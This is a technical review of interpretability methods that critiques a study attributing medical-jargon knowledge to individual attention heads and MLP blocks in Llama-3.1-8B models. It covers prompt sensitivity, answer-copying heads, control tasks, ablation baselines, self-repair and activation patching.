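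L26H3 and L17H24 each get within eight items of the full model's score on JU. This doesn't show that each holds nearly all of the model's knowledge of medical terms, because several other components do almost as well. If Instruct's five best components made their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them would be right on about 89% of the items. The full model gets 76.1%, and multipliers fitted to 4,183 training items raise that by less than a point. The top components therefore probably fail on mostly the same items, as one would expect if they all pass on the same decision.

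The position of L17H24 roughly shows when the model makes that decision. A head in layer 17 can use only what the earlier layers have computed, and its output already favours the correct letter on three quarters of the items. Either earlier components have already matched the term to a definition, or L17H24 does the matching itself when it selects which option to attend to. In both cases the model must have formed some usable meaning of *hydromyelia* in the layers where the map is blank.

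The signal on JI is weaker and more scattered, and the two models' top-five lists have no component in common. Keng and Sun infer that the ability to recognise jargon in context is spread over more of the network. That may be true, but doubtful labels could also explain the result. Half of the JI labels contradict the judgments of the experts who marked the terms, so even a component that tracks unfamiliarity perfectly will get a mediocre score. A different sample of terms could also easily reorder the list, because Instruct's five best components are within 1.3 points of each other and the 95% margin of error on each score is about ±1.8 points.

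On JI the best components also beat the full models, by 2.5 points in Instruct and 5.5 in UltraMedical. Keng and Sun attribute this to competing signals in the total. A constant bias towards one label, such as UltraMedical's towards "jargon", would have the same effect, because a component that lacks the bias could score higher than the full model even if it were no better at telling the two kinds of term apart.

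### One prompt template per task

All of these rankings come from a single prompt template for each test. Chang and colleagues' results give reason to worry about that. They computed the accuracy of every component under two different prompts and correlated the two sets of scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For Llama-2-7B, averaged over five tasks, the correlation was:

- 0.80 when only the solved examples in the prompt changed
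- 0.57 between templates that differed only slightly, for instance by a space or a line break
- 0.34 between templates picked at random

The lists of top components were even less stable. Two random templates typically shared only about one of their five best components. On two of the tasks, a yes/no reading test and a test of whether two questions are paraphrases, they shared almost none. Llama-3-8B, which is closer to the models that Keng and Sun studied, had slightly higher correlations, 0.83 across solved examples and 0.40 across random templates. On the task of judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, perhaps the most similar of the eight to JI, the correlation across templates was only 0.25.

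The figure of 0.80 does not apply to JU and JI, because their prompts contain no solved examples. The figure of 0.34 may be too low for them, though. Chang and colleagues' templates often used different label words, and a head that raises the logit of "Yes" need not raise that of "True", whereas Keng and Sun's labels are always letters. Small changes in format can also affect the full model much more than its parts. With two nearly identical templates for classifying news, the full model's accuracy was 39% and 89%, but the component scores still correlated at 0.81.

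L26H3 and L17H24 might not stay at the top for JU if the prompt changed. Keng and Sun could have checked this with their prompt variants, but they used those only to compare the accuracy of the full models. Their decomposition takes about five minutes per model on JU and eight on JI, so running it on every variant for both models would take under an hour and a half. The JI variant that swaps "yes" and "no" would be especially informative, because the swap should change which letter a component promotes if it responds to the term, but not if it promotes A regardless of the term.

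Changing the subject of the questions seems to matter less than changing the template. Chang and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B's best component from a general test of whether one sentence follows from another on a medical version of that test. It scored 55.9%, compared with 46.8% for the full model and 57.0% for the best component on the medical items. A component that does well on medical questions may therefore score well mainly because of the kind of question, not the medical content.

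### What direct contributions miss

The sum contains only what each component writes at the last position of the prompt. If an MLP block in layer 5 adds the spinal-cord association at "elia", that output is not one of the 1,057 vectors. Any direct contribution that results is attributed to the later heads that carry the association to the last position.

Even at the last position, a component can affect the answer without contributing directly to any letter. Suppose the earlier example had a fifth component, an early block that contributes 0.0 to A and 0.0 to B. Suppose also that the MLP block depends on this block's output, and that without it the MLP block's contribution to B, the right answer, falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Removing the early block then leaves 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B, so the answer changes from B to A. McGrath and colleagues would say that the early block's direct effect is zero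 and its total effect is large. The total effect is the change in the output when an intervention can spread through the rest of the network, and the indirect effect is the part that travels by routes other than the direct one.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes two such routes, in addition to the scale problem. Later heads can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, so its direct contribution may have the wrong sign. Later MLP blocks can also turn an output unrelated to the answer tokens into one that favours them, and because this transformation is nonlinear, no linear reading of the earlier output will reveal it. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates transformers into readable programs, adds a third route, through components that mainly determine where a later head attends.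 A block that marked the matching definition in JU would work this way, and its own output might not favour any letter.

The RASP paper also warns that multiplying such a component's output directly by the output matrix gives a number that describes a side effect. Its own method first multiplies the output by the matrix of the later head that uses it, then by the output matrix. This requires knowing in advance which later head uses the output, and a ranking of 1,056 components does not provide that information.

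The problem is worst for early layers, but it affects late ones too. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, reports late heads in Google's Gemma whose direct contribution was zero. Ablating them still changed the wrong sign's lead over the correct one, because they acted through later MLP blocks. On prompts about simple facts, McGrath and colleagues found that direct contributions correlated poorly with the effects of ablating whole layers, except in the late layers. So a high score on Keng and Sun's JU map is reasonable evidence that a component helps to write the answer, but a score at chance is hardly evidence either way.

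### Other ways to assign credit

A direct test of total effect would ablate each component in turn. For JU that means 1,056 runs for each of 1,495 items, or nearly 1.6 million runs, compared with 1,495 for the decomposition. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers often use gradients as a first pass because they take less compute. A gradient gives the slope of the logit with respect to each component's output, and multiplying slope by output estimates the effect of removing the component, including indirect routes. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same as the output is reduced to zero, which is often false in a network with many nonlinear steps. Normalisation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the error, since Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching, a related gradient method, was not significantly more accurate in their models without normalisation.

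A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from different positions, so its direct contribution can be split further into one part per position. This takes little extra computation, and the parts still add up to the same total. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to separate the influence of two groups of input tokens. On JU, it would show whether L17H24's push towards B comes from the position of the letter B, the text of the second definition or the term. The vector at the letter's position may already include information that earlier heads moved there, so the result would need careful interpretation.

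Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, divide the components themselves into neurons, each a key with its value. An MLP block in Llama-7B has 11,008 of them. They score a neuron by how much it raises the log probability of the correct word when added to the residual stream at that point:

score = log P(word | stream with the neuron's output) − log P(word | stream without it)

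Unlike a raw logit, this score does not increase when a neuron raises every word's logit equally. It also depends on what the stream already contains. To test the score, they set the ten top-scoring MLP neurons for each sentence to zero, using sentences whose missing word was a country, a colour, a month or something similar. The probability of the correct word in Llama-7B fell from 21.5% to 9.2%. With ten neurons chosen by a score close to the direct contribution, it fell to 10.8%. The improvement is small, and it would probably be smaller on JU, where comparing only the five letters removes any change common to all five.

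The neurons that Yu and Ananiadou found with both scores were in layers 17 to 31 of Llama-7B, which has 32 layers like Keng and Sun's models. The strong JU components are in the same range, although Yu and Ananiadou's sentences weren't medical and their answers weren't letters. The match may be partly coincidence, since the models and the units differ. Still, it suggests that the upper half of the JU map shows where models of this design write answers in general, and gives little information about medical terms.

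Yu and Ananiadou then look for the neurons that activate the high-scoring ones, a step that Keng and Sun's method does not include. They call the high-scoring neurons value neurons and the ones that activate them query neurons. To find query neurons, they rank earlier neurons by how closely their outputs match a value neuron's key. Many of the neurons found this way were in the shallow and middle MLP blocks and had little direct effect on the answer. Setting 1,000 shallow query neurons to zero for each sentence lowered the probability of the correct word in Llama-7B by about 95%, compared with 1.1% for 1,000 random neurons. Random neurons are a lenient control, since many of them may do very little on a given sentence. A stricter control would have used neurons that were equally active but matched the keys less well.

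The query neurons also varied more from sentence to sentence. Among the top 300 for each sentence in Llama-7B, about 14% of the value neurons recurred in most sentences about the same kind of knowledge, such as capitals, but only 5% of the query neurons did. This would be expected if early neurons respond to the particular country and later ones help to name capitals in general. On JU, too, anything specific to *hydromyelia* is more likely to be found a step or more before the components that write the letter.

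## Ruling out answer format, general skill and chance

L17H24 and L26H3 tie for the highest score on JU in Instruct, but they may only be copying the letter of an option that earlier layers have selected. A component with a high JI score might be good at yes/no questions in general. With 1,056 components, some will also score above chance by luck.

### Heads that copy a letter

A model may recognise the right option but fail to name its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, saw this in Chinchilla, a family of models from Google DeepMind. On MMLU, where chance is 25%, the version with seven billion weights scored 26% when they compared the logits of the letters, but 32% when they compared the texts of the options. The version with 70 billion weights scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. It was also the only one of three sizes to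 score above chance on questions that needed no knowledge, where the model had to pick the option that matched a word in the question.

To see how the largest model produces the letter, Lieberum and colleagues computed each component's direct contribution and subtracted its average over the four letters. Of about 5,200 components, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and raise that label's logit. Where they attend depends on what earlier components have written at the end of the prompt. One earlier head moves information there from the text of the right option and affects the answer mostly through the correct letter heads. This information seems to be partly the option's position, such as "second item in the list". This explanation worked less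 well when random letters replaced A to D. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also divides the process into two stages, deciding on an option and then binding it to its symbol.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied several models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They reordered the options so that the answer was A in one run and B in another. They then used activation patching, copying the vector at the end of the prompt from one run into the other, one layer at a time, to see which layers changed the answer. One to three middle layers, and mainly their attention heads, determined the letter. In later layers, a few heads made that letter more probable. In Olmo 7B Instruct, a single head produced most of the effect in the middle layers.

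One of their tests used questions like "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" The question contains the answer, so the model only has to find the letter of the correct option. The layers that mattered were largely the same as on MMLU and on a test of common sense. Much of the JU map would therefore probably look the same if it were made with questions like these.

### Is L17H24 one of these heads?

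Two papers single out L17H24 on questions unrelated to medicine. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that select an option and copy it. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. The researchers took the query at the end of the prompt and checked which option's final line break had the best-matching key. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, L17H24 was the best head for choosing a suitable reply in a conversation. On MMLU, the best head was L16H19.

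Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, although it comes from the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used four-option factual questions that the model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after reading an argument for a wrong option. They copied the output of one component at a time from the run with the correct answer into the run with the wrong one. Copying the output of head L17H24 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the next best head, L30H27. Copying only L17H24's attention pattern, and not the information it read from the attended positions, still raised the probability by 42 points. The head seems to do little more than copy the option it attends to.

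The three most influential heads in that experiment, L17H24, L30H27 and L31H1, are all among Instruct's five best components on JU. Three of the top ten (L31H1, L18H20 and L22H19) are also among its five best on JI. Ten heads are 1% of the total, so this much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. L17H24 is probably a general answer-selecting head, and its JU score probably reflects a decision about the definition more than knowledge of the term.

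It is less clear whether L17H24 also makes that decision. Sun and colleagues found that its attention depends mostly on one feature of the vectors at each option's tokens. When they strengthened the feature at an option, the model chose that option more often. This suggests that earlier layers mark an option with the feature and L17H24 attends to the marked option. This could happen on JU, where the term comes before the definitions, so information about the term can reach the definitions' tokens. Tulchinskii and colleagues describe a match in meaning between the query and the option, which would mean that the head does some of the comparing itself. One could test this by running a JU item but giving L17H24 the query from a different item. If the head still attended to the right definition for the original item, earlier layers must have made the match.

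There is much less evidence about L26H3. It isn't among the ten most influential heads in either of Sun and colleagues' tasks, so restoring it alone changed the probability of the original answer by about four points at most. It also lies outside layers 12 to 21, where Tulchinskii and colleagues found most of the heads that worked across their tests. But it comes nine layers after L17H24, so it could be one of the later heads that strengthen a letter already chosen. If so, the two heads should usually favour the same letter, even when that letter is wrong. Keng and Sun could check this from the contributions they stored.

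### A control that JU lacks

Keng and Sun did not run a non-jargon version of JU, which could be built from everyday words such as *kettle*, each with a passage and five definitions. The wrong options should be near misses chosen by the same ranking, perhaps the definitions of *saucepan* and *teapot*. The full model would probably find these items easier, so each component's accuracy should be compared with the full model's on the same test. If L26H3 came as close to the full model on words like *kettle* as it does on terms like *hydromyelia*, its JU score would not be evidence of medical knowledge in particular.

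Questions about everyday words still require the model to know what words mean. A second control could remove that requirement, as the question about corn does, by stating the correct definition of *hydromyelia* in the prompt before the options. Components that do well on this control can write the letter of an option that matches the prompt. A component that did well on JU and *kettle* but not on this control might contribute to word meaning in general, and one that did well only on JU would be a candidate for medical knowledge. There may be very few of either, because direct contributions miss so much.

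### Nine components that work in two fields

Keng and Sun did run controls for JI. They built a second version of the test, with 2,990 items, from abstracts of materials-science papers in which tags mark the names of materials, properties, methods and so on. Half the items are tagged phrases, which serve as the jargon. For the other half, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how technical untagged words seemed, from 1 to 5, and drew from those rated 3 to 5. The rating instructions give *temperature* as an example of a 3 and *stochastic* as an example of a 5.

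Their other control was BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, which they put into the same A/B format. Nine components of Instruct ranked in the top 50 on both jargon tests but not on BoolQ. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Component | Medical JI | Materials JI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20H10 | 56.2 | 76.9 | 50.5 |
| L18H26 | 55.3 | 73.5 | 53.9 |
| L29H16 | 53.2 | 67.3 | 53.3 |
| L15H11 | 55.2 | 61.9 | 53.1 |
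| L26H4 | 53.7 | 60.7 | 44.8 |
| L19H5 | 57.1 | 60.5 | 34.9 |
| MLP-19 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| L26H27 | 57.0 | 59.0 | 51.0 |
| L21H18 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 50.1 |
| *Full model* | *58.8* | *73.9* | *81.6* |

Keng and Sun suggest that some of these components, above all L20H10 and L18H26, encode a notion of specialised terminology that isn't tied to one field. The best evidence is L20H10, which beats the full model on materials science but scores close to chance on BoolQ.

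The filter is weaker than it looks because it uses ranks rather than scores. L29H16 scores 53.2% on medical JI and 53.3% on BoolQ, but the filter counts only the medical JI score as a signal, because the cutoff for the top 50 differs between the two tests. The BoolQ cutoff must be at least 53.9%, since L18H26 scored that and missed the list.

L19H5 shows a different problem. Its 34.9% on BoolQ keeps it out of the top 50, so the filter treats it as having no general skill. But on a test split evenly between "yes" and "no" answers, 34.9% is as informative as 65.1%. If the test isn't evenly split, the score could instead come from a fixed bias. A component that always answered "no" would get 35% if 65% of the right answers were "yes". A fairer filter would use a balanced set of questions and exclude components far from 50% in either direction.

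Besides lacking jargon, BoolQ asks a different question in each item, whereas JI's medical and materials-science prompts ask almost the same one. Since component rankings change with the prompt template, some of the nine may be included because of the shared wording. L15H11 also raises doubt, because it was among the ten most influential heads on both of Sun and colleagues' tasks, neither of which involved jargon. A closer control would keep the JI prompt and passages but ask something else about the term, such as whether it names a part of the body.

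Term length also predicts the label in the materials-science items. The jargon items are whole tagged phrases and the others are single tokens, so any term of several words is jargon. In medical JI, long phrases are probably also more likely to be labelled jargon. A component that responded only to length would do well on materials science, slightly better than chance on medical JI and no better than chance on BoolQ, as L20H10 does. This doesn't show that L20H10 detects length, but its accuracy on single-word terms alone would be a better test of Keng and Sun's interpretation.

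The labels may also penalise a component that detects jargon in general. Such a component would flag words like *stochastic*, which is specialised and unfamiliar to many readers, but the correct answer for these words is "no" because they aren't materials-science terms.

### How far luck could go

A component that guessed on JI would score 50% on average. With 2,990 items, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,990) = 0.0091, or 0.9 percentage points

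If all 1,056 components were guessing, the best would typically score 53%, about 3.3 standard errors above the average. The figures in this part are simple arithmetic, not results from Keng and Sun, and they assume that the components guess independently. The same calculation for JU, which has 1,495 items with five options each, gives just over 23%. The best components on both tests score well above these levels.

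All nine components in the table score far above 53% on materials science. On medical JI, seven score at least 55.2%, which is also unlikely to be luck. Of the other two, L26H4 scores 53.7%, which is probably more than luck, but L29H16 scores 53.2%, which the best of 1,056 random guessers would reach about one time in five.

A component could also beat chance on both tests for unrelated reasons. Two lists of 50 drawn at random from 1,056 components would share

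50 × 50 / 1,056 = 2.4 components

on average, and removing BoolQ's top 50 would lower this slightly. Nine is about four times as many, and if the lists were independent, the probability of getting nine or more would be below one in a thousand. But all nine are in layers 15 to 29. If only the 561 components from layer 15 upwards had a realistic chance of scoring well, two random lists would share about 4.5. The overlap would still be larger than expected, but several of the nine could be there by coincidence.

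Keng and Sun could also choose components using their 1,200 separate JI training items, which would avoid the slight inflation from choosing them by their test scores.

### Control tasks

The idea of comparing a score with the score from meaningless labels comes from research on probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the activations. For example, a probe for parts of speech could memorise that "walk" is a verb without using any information about grammar.

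To measure this, they designed control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the recipe: give every distinct word a random label, then relabel the whole text accordingly, so that "walk" might be an adjective wherever it occurs. A probe can only learn such labels word by word. Hewitt and Liang then compute

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

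On parts of speech, they found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

Low selectivity can be hard to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe was contributing little. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode random labels. Its doubt seems justified, since activations usually carry information about which word the model is processing, and a probe can use that information to recover a label attached to the word.

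Component accuracy involves no training, so it can't benefit from memorisation, but picking the best of 1,056 components gives a similar advantage. The equivalent control for JI would be to assign the labels to terms at random, find the best component and repeat this many times. This wouldn't require assuming that components are independent, as the 53% figure does, and it would take little compute because the contributions are already stored.

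Testing with random labels rules out luck, but not reliance on a clue such as the length of a term. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in probes on Llama 3.1 8B and another model. The probes could have relied on each activation's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

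For the materials-science test, one could shuffle the labels only among terms with the same number of words. A component that responded only to length would score about the same as before. If L20H10's score fell substantially from 76.9%, length alone could not explain the original result.

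## Removing components to see whether they matter

L17H24 and L26H3 each favour the right letter on 75.5% of the JU items in Instruct, but the model might answer just as well without either of them. To find out, a researcher removes a component's output while the model runs, repeats the test and calculates

drop = accuracy of the intact model − accuracy after the removal

Any removal can do some damage, so the researcher also removes comparable components at random and checks whether they cause a smaller drop.

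Keng and Sun set a component's output to zero before it enters the residual stream, so the drop includes the component's indirect effects as well as its direct contribution. They do this at every token position, so the drop also combines the component's effects at the term, among the definitions and at the end of the prompt. Removing L17H24 only at the last position would show how much of its effect comes from writing the letter.

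### Choosing a replacement value

Zero is the simplest replacement, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. Suppose a component outputs 5.2 when a statement is true and 4.8 when it is false. Training has fitted the later layers to inputs of about 5, so they may behave erratically when given a zero, even though the outputs for true and false statements differ by only 0.4. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt later ones that matter for the task. A drop in performance after zeroing therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has lost any knowledge.

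Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. Let a be the component's normal value on a prompt, b its value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, m the midpoint of the two, and v the replacement:

dose = 2 × (m − v) / (b − a)

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and −1 gives the component the value it would have for the opposite answer. In the example, zeroing the component gives a dose of 2 × (5 − 0) / (4.8 − 5.2) = −25 on a true statement and +25 on a false one. In both cases, zeroing pushes the component far past its normal value for "false", so it could bias the answers as well as remove information.

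The usual alternatives are:

- mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts
- resample ablation, which substitutes its output on another prompt
- optimal ablation, which substitutes the constant that does the least harm to the model's predictions

Replacing a component's output with its average over all JU items would remove only what differs between items and keep what the component writes on every item, such as a signal to reply with a letter. This makes the average a good choice for L17H24. Resampling would be harder to interpret because the head would then promote the answer to a different item. That letter would be wrong four times out of five, so the drop would reflect both lost support for the right letter and added support for a wrong one.

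Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, recommend avoiding zeroing because it changes the length of the final vector the most. For one head in a small research model, zeroing sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been contributing to it. Keng and Sun report results only for zeroing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check, and the same check would be useful for JU.

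### L17H24 and the other high scorers

Keng and Sun list five single removals per model and test. For JU, the drops in percentage points are:

| Instruct | Drop | UltraMedical | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L17H24 | 6.49 | L17H24 | 7.29 |
| L30H27 | 0.67 | MLP-29 | 0.67 |
| MLP-28 | 0.33 | L22H19 | 0.67 |
| L31H1 | 0.20 | L31H1 | 0.27 |
| MLP-26 | 0.20 | L30H27 | 0.20 |
| *Largest of ten random components* | 0.20 | *Largest of ten random components* | 0.40 |

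L17H24 stands out in both models. Without it, Instruct gets 97 fewer items right, while removing any other component on its list lowers that number by no more than ten. But even without L17H24, Instruct still scores 69.6% and keeps about 88% of its original lead over chance.

L26H3 has the same component accuracy as L17H24 in Instruct, yet it isn't on the list. The components that Keng and Sun describe as the top five aren't the five with the highest accuracy. They appear in order of drop, so they are probably the ones with the largest drops within a larger group of high scorers. Keng and Sun don't report the drop from removing L26H3, but if this reading is right, it is at most 0.20 points, or three items.

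The results for L31H1 also support the conclusion that the model can do without a component that reliably contributes to the right answer, and here no inference is needed. In Instruct, L31H1's direct contribution favours the right letter on 74.4% of items, almost as often as the full model answers correctly, but removing it reduces the number of correct answers by three.

Their positions in the network may explain much of the difference. L31H1 is in the last layer, where only one MLP block can still use its output. By then many other components have contributed towards the same letter, so removing L31H1 rarely changes the result. Fourteen layers follow L17H24. If later heads such as L26H3 copy the letter it favours, removing L17H24 also weakens their contributions. Recalculating L26H3's component accuracy in a model without L17H24 would test this.

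The small drops are also net figures. A loss of ten items could mean that ten right answers became wrong, or that 60 became wrong and 50 wrong ones became right. Under a sign test, the probability that chance would produce a split at least this uneven is about 0.002 in the first case and about 0.4 in the second. Reporting both counts would make the smaller drops more informative, as would reporting the average change in the right letter's lead over the other four.

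### How later layers hide the damage

A small drop has another possible explanation. When researchers remove a component, later ones often change their outputs in ways that offset the loss. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair and measure it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the removed component's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

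McGrath and colleagues studied this with 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for the sport of a baseball player. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, so zeroing can't explain their results. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect, and late MLP layers suppressed the favoured token less. When the replaced layer was around the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the cause.

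Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after removing single heads too, on ordinary text and in several families of models. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes more than making up for the removal. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to the final normalisation. Removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the logits that remain. This part of self-repair can't preserve accuracy on JU, because rescaling never changes which letter has the highest logit.

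Some of the rest comes from components that oppose the removed one. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of B, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over its function. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in GPT-2 Small on a task about names to two heads of this kind.

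This kind of opposition is common in Llama-3.1-8B even when no component is removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. When they scaled one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The pattern was clearest in the first two thirds of the network, which includes layer 17 but not layer 26. They measured whole layers, so their results don't show how much of L17H24's push towards a letter the next layer cancels.

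Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair is only the release of opposition that was already there. They asked four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether statements were true, and varied the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most. A dormant backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal is largely gone, then rise. Of 81 later directions (mostly single neurons or parts of heads), 68 instead responded steadily to the strength of the signal, 52 of them by opposing it. The evidence for a steady response is good, but it comes from one true/false task and from directions chosen because their weights favour or suppress words like "true" and "lie". It seems too narrow to support a single explanation of self-repair.

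Other results suggest that some components partly compensate when others are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Removing the three heads that mainly copy "Mary" reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their normal outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examines the removal of ten heads from GPT-2 XL and attributes 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair to components outside a set of known suppressing heads. Those components could include opposing neurons as well as backups, so this is weaker evidence.

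The two accounts may be compatible. The backups in Gong and colleagues' study already contributed 0.57 before the removal, and their contribution grew gradually as more of the main heads were removed. A component with a steady response would behave the same way.

Under either account, a small drop for L26H3 could mean that its vote was superfluous or that later components made up for its loss. Gong and colleagues' method would help to separate these. For each component, they calculate

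growth = effect of removing it once the main components are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

On JU, one would remove L17H24, then L26H3 as well, and compare the additional drop with the drop from removing L26H3 alone. A much larger additional drop would suggest that either head can partly compensate for the loss of the other. To test whether later components compensate for the loss of L26H3, one would remove it while holding all later components at their normal outputs.

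### Removing twenty at once

Removing many components together leaves fewer to compensate. When Keng and Sun removed the top twenty components by accuracy, both models fell to chance on JU, a loss of about 56 points for Instruct. If no component outside the list lowers accuracy by more than 0.20 points by itself, the twenty separate drops add up to less than 11 points, and the joint loss is at least five times their sum. In GPT-2 Small, removing the main heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing them separately.

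Redundancy and self-repair would both produce such a gap, but so could accumulated damage from zeroing twenty outputs. A score at chance doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because Keng and Sun compare only the logits of the five letters. The model would score about 20% whether it had lost the definitions or could no longer produce sensible text. Measuring how well the damaged model predicts ordinary text would help distinguish the two. Gong and colleagues made this check and found that removing the heads their method selected changed predictions on unrelated text only slightly.

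On JI, removing the top components and removing random ones led to similarly shallow declines. Removing any single listed component lowered the score by at most 0.43 points, while removing one of ten random components in UltraMedical lowered it by 1.1. Keng and Sun conclude that JI relies on the combined contributions of many components.

This is possible, but the test could hardly have shown anything else. On JI, Instruct starts only 8.8 points above chance and UltraMedical only 3.1 points, so neither model's accuracy can fall much further. Removing a component with a constant bias towards "jargon" could also raise accuracy and hide a real loss elsewhere. The yes-minus-no margin would again be a better measure than accuracy, but JI's labels are so doubtful that even the margin might not reveal specialised components.

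### What a matched control would be

The gap between targeted and random removal on JU is large, but the two sets of components differ in more than accuracy. Keng and Sun drew their random components from everything outside the top twenty. Only 32 of the 1,056 components are MLP blocks, so a random set of twenty has fewer than one on average, and more than half of these sets have none. The top sets include MLP-29, which is among the five most accurate JU components in both models, and MLP-28, which is among the top five in UltraMedical. In a standard transformer with 32 heads per layer, one MLP block has about 64 times as many weights as one head, so removing an MLP block is likely to be a much larger intervention.

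The random components also come from all 32 layers, while the strong JU components are in layers 17 to 31. It is hard to say which way this biases the comparison, because an early component can affect more of the network, but many early heads may do little on these prompts. Keng and Sun used a single random seed, so their random curve follows one sequence of components and doesn't show how much the results would vary across other sequences.

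A matched control would replace each head in the top set with a random head from the same layer, and each MLP block with one from the nearest layer whose block isn't in the set. The replacements' outputs would also match the originals' in typical size, because zeroing a large output changes the residual stream more. One would draw perhaps 100 such sets and report the range of drops. Keng and Sun's decomposition of JU takes five minutes, so testing 100 sets of twenty components would probably take about eight hours per model.

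Gong and colleagues matched their control more closely. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 most similar to the real set in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets didn't expose the backup heads, so their result wasn't just a response to any disruption of that size. On JU, matching for damage to the task would make no sense, because the comparison measures that damage. Matching for damage to ordinary text prediction instead would show whether the top twenty matter more to JU than other sets that disrupt the model equally.

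Even a perfectly matched random set can't show that the top components are specific to medical terms. L17H24 is probably a general answer-selecting head, so removing it should lower accuracy on many multiple-choice tests. Repeating the removals on the *kettle* items and on items that state the right definition would show how much of the effect is general.

In the table below, low accuracy means close to chance, and a large drop means one that clearly exceeds the drops from matched random removals.

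| Component accuracy | Drop | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The component favours the right answer, and the model partly depends on it (L17H24 on JU) | Whether it uses knowledge of the term or only selects and copies a letter |
| High | Small | The component favours the right answer, but the model can manage without it (L31H1, and probably L26H3) | Whether its vote was superfluous or later components made up for the loss |
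| Low | Large | The component may help through later ones, for example by forming the term's meaning | Whether the drop comes from lost information or from disruption, which mean ablation and unrelated questions would help to separate |
| Low | Small | Neither measure gives evidence of a role in this test | Whether it holds an association that another component also holds, or one that too few items use |

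## Tracing a term from its own tokens to the answer

Keng and Sun's ablations act at every token position at once, so they can't show where in the prompt a component affects the answer. Activation patching can, because it changes one activation at one layer and one position and then measures the effect on the answer.

### One question about two classes of drug

*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026) patched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general-purpose model in Keng and Sun's study, while it answered questions about drug classes. In one prompt, the model must choose which compound is a vasoconstrictor (a drug that narrows blood vessels): A) ergotamine or B) araldite. The answer is A. A second prompt changes only "vasoconstrictor" to "bronchoconstrictor" (a drug that narrows the airways), which makes the answer B.

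The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the vasoconstrictor prompt and save all its activations (the clean run).
2. Run it on the bronchoconstrictor prompt (the changed run).
3. Run the bronchoconstrictor prompt again, but overwrite one vector, say the one at "constrictor" after layer 4, with the vector from the same place in the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual (the patched run).

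If "lead" means the logit of A minus the logit of B, then

recovery = (patched lead − changed lead) / (clean lead − changed lead)

Suppose the lead is 2.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the changed run. If the patch brings it to 0.8, recovery is (0.8 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.6. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the lead, and 1 means it fully restored the clean lead. Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of recovery across the model.

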